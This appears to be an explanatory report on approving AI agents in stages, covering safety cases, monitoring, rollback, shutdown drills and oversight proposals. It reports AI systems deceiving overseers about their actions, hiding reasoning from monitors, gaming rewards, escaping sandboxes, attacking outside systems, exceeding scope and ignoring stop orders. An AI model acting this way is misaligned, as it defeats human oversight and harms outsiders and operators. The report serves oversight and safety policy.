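The read-only stage takes little effort to run, but it tests only the agent's first decisions. After a real restart, the network would look different and the agent might change its plan. A read-only agent can also do harm if it finds a password and includes it in a message.

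The 300 runs on the test network support a failure rate below 1 percent only if they resemble real weekends.

Ten weekends without an outage in the third stage don't justify moving directly to the whole network. If the agent patches 20 servers each weekend, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 percent on the outage rate per server. At that rate, patching all 400 servers in a weekend would cause about six outages.

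This stage is useful mainly because it limits the damage while the company is learning. Suppose each patch has an independent 1 percent chance of causing an outage. Patching 20 servers would cause an average of one outage every five weekends, compared with four every weekend for 400 servers. The company would still have an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one outage during the ten-weekend trial.

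The 20 least important servers are the safest to experiment on, but they may also be the easiest to patch, so a sample with a few servers of each kind is better evidence. The company can leave out the database cluster and any other system whose failure it couldn't tolerate, as long as it doesn't later treat the results as evidence about those systems.

Human approval makes the results harder to interpret, because a clean record depends on both the agent's requests and the engineer's rejections. If the engineer rejects 6 of 200 requests as unsafe, the agent might have made those changes without the approval step, a failure rate of 3 percent. The company should count the rejected requests as failures when it decides whether to remove the approval step. It should also test the engineer by adding a few deliberately unsafe requests, since someone who has approved 190 good ones may stop reading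 carefully.

### When something changes

The company doesn't have to repeat every stage after every change. An agent with a new tool or model version would return to the test network, because it may now take different steps. Adding a new kind of server might require only a new trial on a few live machines. If the agent finds an administrator's password, its permissions have grown without anyone's approval, and it should stop until someone removes the password.

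Staged approval is slow compared with how often new models are released. The trial on live servers takes ten weekends, but OpenAI had a candidate to succeed GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing it. A company that adopted every new model would never finish the third stage. It could skip some releases, but it would miss any safety improvements in them. Ten companies using the same agent could pool results from 200 server patches in one weekend. However, those results would come from ten different networks, and a hazard in one might not exist in the others.

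### Stages inside an AI developer

AI developers use a similar sequence before customers get a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, practical work by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance. During research, when OpenAI is least certain how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding software.

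The employee stage has exposed problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees limited access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole trajectories and gave users more control, then restored limited access.

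This is good evidence that a restricted trial can reveal faults that a checklist misses. But the early stages can harm outsiders if the restrictions fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### Safety cases for AI

Deciding whether an agent should advance to the next stage requires more than a test score. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) re-examines the basis for applying safety cases to the most capable AI models. UL 4600 already requires safety cases for autonomous vehicles.

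A safety case for the patching agent's third stage could begin with the claim that the agent will never take more than one of the 20 servers offline at a time. The argument is that every change must pass through a gate that allows one restart at a time. The evidence includes a proof about the gate, results from the test network, and a record of security staff's attempts to reach the servers without going through the gate.

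The safety case must also answer rebuttals, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. For example, a patch could contain a script that restarts a second server without going through the gate. The company could refuse patches with such scripts, or narrow the claim to patches that engineers have inspected. If it can do neither, the claim fails even if all 300 test runs were clean, since a pass rate would not expose this weakness.

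In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) may continue. It calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Requiring the case before training continues, instead of before release, makes sense because several of that year's attacks on outsiders happened before the models involved were on sale.

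According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation should cover alignment training, isolation and real-time monitoring. Someone other than its author then looks for weaknesses and separately assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the training team must respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. A new finding that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, triggers a plan to pause all affected training. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

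### Arguments written to fit a decision

Critics of safety cases object that a company may decide to proceed and write the argument afterwards. This has happened in aviation. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case was largely a paperwork exercise, because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe given its long service record. The safety case missed the design flaws that probably caused the fire.

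An AI developer has a similar incentive to find its model safe, because a pause costs it money and delays its work. OpenAI's dissent report addresses this incentive, but the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wants members of the board and the technical staff to have vetoes too, and worries that a list of risks encourages people to answer the listed ones and overlook the rest.

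Rules may not be enough if the people applying them want a particular result. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in 2026 and said AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. He argues in his resignation essay, quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, that the problem goes deeper than specific rules or new laws and that companies have to change their culture.

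OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. Besides exceeding its scope, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, according to thezvi. But chief executive Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The decision therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that customers wanted but its safety staff opposed.

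A company can make a safety case more credible by writing down before the tests which results would stop the project. It can also publish how many safety cases its reviewers have rejected. If they have never rejected one, outsiders can't tell whether every project was safe or the reviews were a formality.

### Monitoring and its limits

A safety case rests on assumptions that may stop being true, so someone has to keep checking them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors models that use tools. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. If they detect something suspicious, automated investigators examine the tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another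 30 minutes that a likely violation of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the models' computing use.

An hour is quick for a human investigation, but an agent can do damage in far less time. The clean-up script that deleted a developer's live files in September took 103 seconds. Delayed monitoring can stop an agent from continuing a long attack, but it can't prevent a single irreversible action, which must be checked before the tool call runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that does this in the company's test environments. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

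False alarms can make even a good monitor less useful. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs are harmful, and a monitor catches 9 of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless runs. Staff will receive about 109 alerts, only 9 of them real. After dismissing a dozen false alarms, a reviewer may dismiss the next alert too quickly. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training. Automated monitors had flagged faulty exercises, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags, so those exercises stayed in use longer.

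An agent's own account of its actions can also mislead a monitor. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some advanced internal models conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. Rewarding or punishing a model for its written reasoning during training could teach it to hide what it is really doing, so developers try to avoid this. But Anthropic discovered in spring 2026 that it had accidentally done so in some training runs.

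The company can rely less on the agent's account by checking records that the agent can't edit. For the patching agent, a separate computer could place a test order in the shop every minute. If the orders fail, the company knows that something is wrong, even if the agent reports success. This check won't reveal a stolen password or a disabled firewall, so each kind of damage needs its own source of evidence.

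### Rollback and shutdown drills

Developers can roll back a model, returning it to an earlier saved state. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company resumed training from a version saved before the model had learned this behaviour, and changed the exercises that had produced it.

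A customer can restore a server in the same way, but only the parts it has saved. Rollback doesn't retrieve a sent email, a payment or a leaked password, and it doesn't repair computers that have installed a malicious package. The company should therefore classify actions by whether it can undo them, and allow the irreversible ones last, if at all.

Stopping an agent also takes preparation. In the patching example, the agent writes its plan into a job scheduler. If an engineer stops the agent at midnight, the scheduler may still restart a server at 2 a.m. To shut everything down, the engineer has to cancel the scheduled jobs, withdraw the agent's credentials and stop any other programs it started. The engineer can't rely on telling the agent to stop, since OpenClaw kept deleting messages after Summer Yue told it to stop.

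In a shutdown drill, engineers stop the agent at random points on the test network, measure how long it keeps making changes, and check what it left half finished. If 60 such drills leave every service working, the rule of three supports a claim that fewer than 5 percent of stops would break something. Engineers should also deliberately stop the agent at some of the worst moments, such as the middle of a database conversion. If they find no safe way to stop it there, they may let the agent finish that step or reserve the task for people.

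A drill on a copied network may miss a dependency of the real one, and stopping one agent is much easier than stopping hundreds that can communicate. The drill also assumes that somebody will give the order to stop. 卜 reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, training runs pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. An automatic pause would be riskier for an agent working on live servers, because the pause could cause an outage.

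### Incident reports

Incident reports let other developers and customers learn from a failure without repeating it. OpenAI's guidelines require the company to tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and to publish its findings after an investigation. The guidelines also require records of agents' activity that nobody can alter.

An incident report is more useful if it covers attempts as well as damage. thezvi wants OpenAI to count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts a harmful action, even if a safeguard prevents it or the model gives up. For the patching agent, this would mean reporting a request to delete a database even if the gate blocked the request.

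Existing laws cover only part of this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the loss of one company's database would usually not count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated by this law and the EU AI Act, applies to its released models and only in some cases to models it uses internally.

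### Certification that can change quickly

Companies can, on their own, approve agents in stages, monitor them after release and run drills. The political dispute is over whether outsiders should check this work and be able to stop a release.

Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis wants a certification process that can change as fast as the technology. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that supervises US brokers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that AI developers would fund the new body and a board of mostly independent experts would run it. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

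A technical body's main advantage is speed, since it can replace an obsolete test within weeks, whereas a legislature may need years. Common tests would also protect careful developers from competitors that skip testing. Hassabis said in October that certification should be "proportionate with the risks" and able to change quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*. He warned that incidents could become major within the next couple of years if companies and governments don't do more to secure these systems.

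Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. The body would depend on money from the companies it judges. A 30-day review would cover the model before customers connect it to their own systems, so a certificate for an agent would have to name the permissions and settings it covers.

### Evaluators inside the company

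Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges, company laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Permanent evaluators could examine training and internal use as they happen, before the company has prepared a report. They could also follow up suspicious results, which is difficult on a short visit. METR spent six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. METR and its partner Redwood Research reviewed about 1,300 long transcripts, but had no direct access to some of the infrastructure or to the main model involved.

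However, access doesn't give the evaluators power to stop anything. They may also depend on the company for their next contract, or become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day. Amodei's wider plan would partly address this. TechCentral reports that he favours a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models. The evaluators could give the agency evidence, but only if their agreement with the company allows it.

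### Continuous assurance without a licence

Jeffrey Depp of the Committee for Justice, a US advocacy group, accepts most of the case against a single pre-release test and concludes that governments shouldn't license AI at all. He argues in *Certified Uncertain* that much of the knowledge needed for safety doesn't exist until hospitals, banks and other users combine a released model with their own data and tools. Many companies trying different safeguards can discover this knowledge, which a central examiner can't collect in advance.

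Depp borrows a principle from drug manufacturing, that quality has to be built into a product because testing can't add it afterwards. Anthropic has some evidence for this. It further trained a model on 80 exercises in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to escape its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Neither the original model nor several models that Anthropic had released misbehaved as much. The simulations can't show how much harm better exercises prevent in real use, but they suggest that finding faults during training can be worth more than another test at the end.

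Licensing would also have side effects. Large developers can afford lawyers and audits more easily than small ones, so they may welcome rules that keep competitors out. Customers could mistake a certificate for a guarantee. Approval might also prevent injured people from getting compensation. In Riegel v. Medtronic, the US Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval of a medical device barred state-law claims about its design and labelling.

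Depp would rely on existing liability law and assign responsibility according to control and fault. The patching agent's maker would pay if it had misrepresented the agent's test results, and the customer would pay if it had given the agent an administrator's password against the instructions. Depp cites a 2026 study of medical-device litigation by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that lawsuits temporarily reduced the number of new products but also led companies to develop safer ones.

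Liability works best when the damage is limited and the company can pay for it. An agent restricted to 60 web servers can cause only limited loss, and its maker or customer can insure against it. An agent that publishes malicious code in a public registry can harm thousands of strangers, who may never learn where the code came from. Compensation protects them much less, so the case for outside control before release is stronger for agents with wide access than for agents with narrow permissions.

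### Mandatory audits

Illinois's SB 315 makes audits a legal requirement. A developer can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive, and a developer that chooses its own evaluators can stop inviting the critical ones. A legal duty removes that choice. The state also doesn't need to know what a safe model looks like, because the auditor can check whether the developer followed its own safety plan. For example, if the plan says that every priority alert gets a response within 30 minutes, the auditor can check the response times.

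The weakness is that a developer can follow a poor plan perfectly. Auditors may also compete for clients by being lenient, unless somebody checks their work. An annual audit could miss most of the model versions that customers used between audits.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and will support state laws until Congress acts. Depp would see a large developer's support for regulation as a warning sign, since such rules may burden smaller competitors more.

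### Where the proposals part

| Proposal | Who reads the evidence | Who can refuse release | Who pays for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive certification | A standards body that developers fund | At first the developer, later the standards body | The developer, for up to 30 days before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | The developer, unless the law creates an agency with that power | The developer, if it acts on a warning |
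| Continuous assurance | Developers and customers, and courts after harm | The developer, or a customer who declines to use the product | No required delay, but injured people carry the loss until someone compensates them |
| Mandatory audits | An auditor, and any authority that receives the report | The developer, unless the law makes release depend on the audit | The developer pays for the audit, and for any delay it causes |

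The proposals can be combined. For example, embedded evaluators could collect evidence for a certification body, and both could exist alongside liability. The main disagreement is over who should have the power to refuse approval. Depp objects to giving a government that power, while Hassabis and Amodei would eventually give it to someone outside the company.

Some developers want common rules because delaying a model can put them behind competitors. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers followed similar standards. It proposes shared capability limits. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds a limit.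 The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between developers and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is even less suitable for approving agents because it doesn't depend on their permissions. A patching agent that can only read scan results has the same perplexity as one with administrator rights on 400 servers if both use the same model. A developer may use a capability limit to decide when to strengthen its safeguards, but a customer still has to approve the agent's permissions.

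### What exists by late 2026

Most existing arrangements are voluntary. Depp describes a US executive order of 2 June 2026 that lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. In September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends testing before and during use, but lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

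AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links certification to insurance. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a financial reason to test it properly and to charge more if it has dangerous permissions. But this incentive applies only to losses the policy covers, which may exclude harm to third parties. Insurers also need a record of past claims to set accurate prices, and rare disasters produce few claims.

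The evidence that these arrangements reduce harm is still indirect. Companies have described finding faults in limited trials and stopping releases, but these accounts don't show how much damage would otherwise have occurred. A better study would compare outages and data losses per thousand runs of similar work between companies that widen permissions in stages and those that grant them all at once. Companies that choose the slower method may also be more careful in other ways, so the fairest comparison would assign the method at random. A provider with many customers could do this for low-risk tasks by randomizing how quickly each customer's agent gains new permissions.
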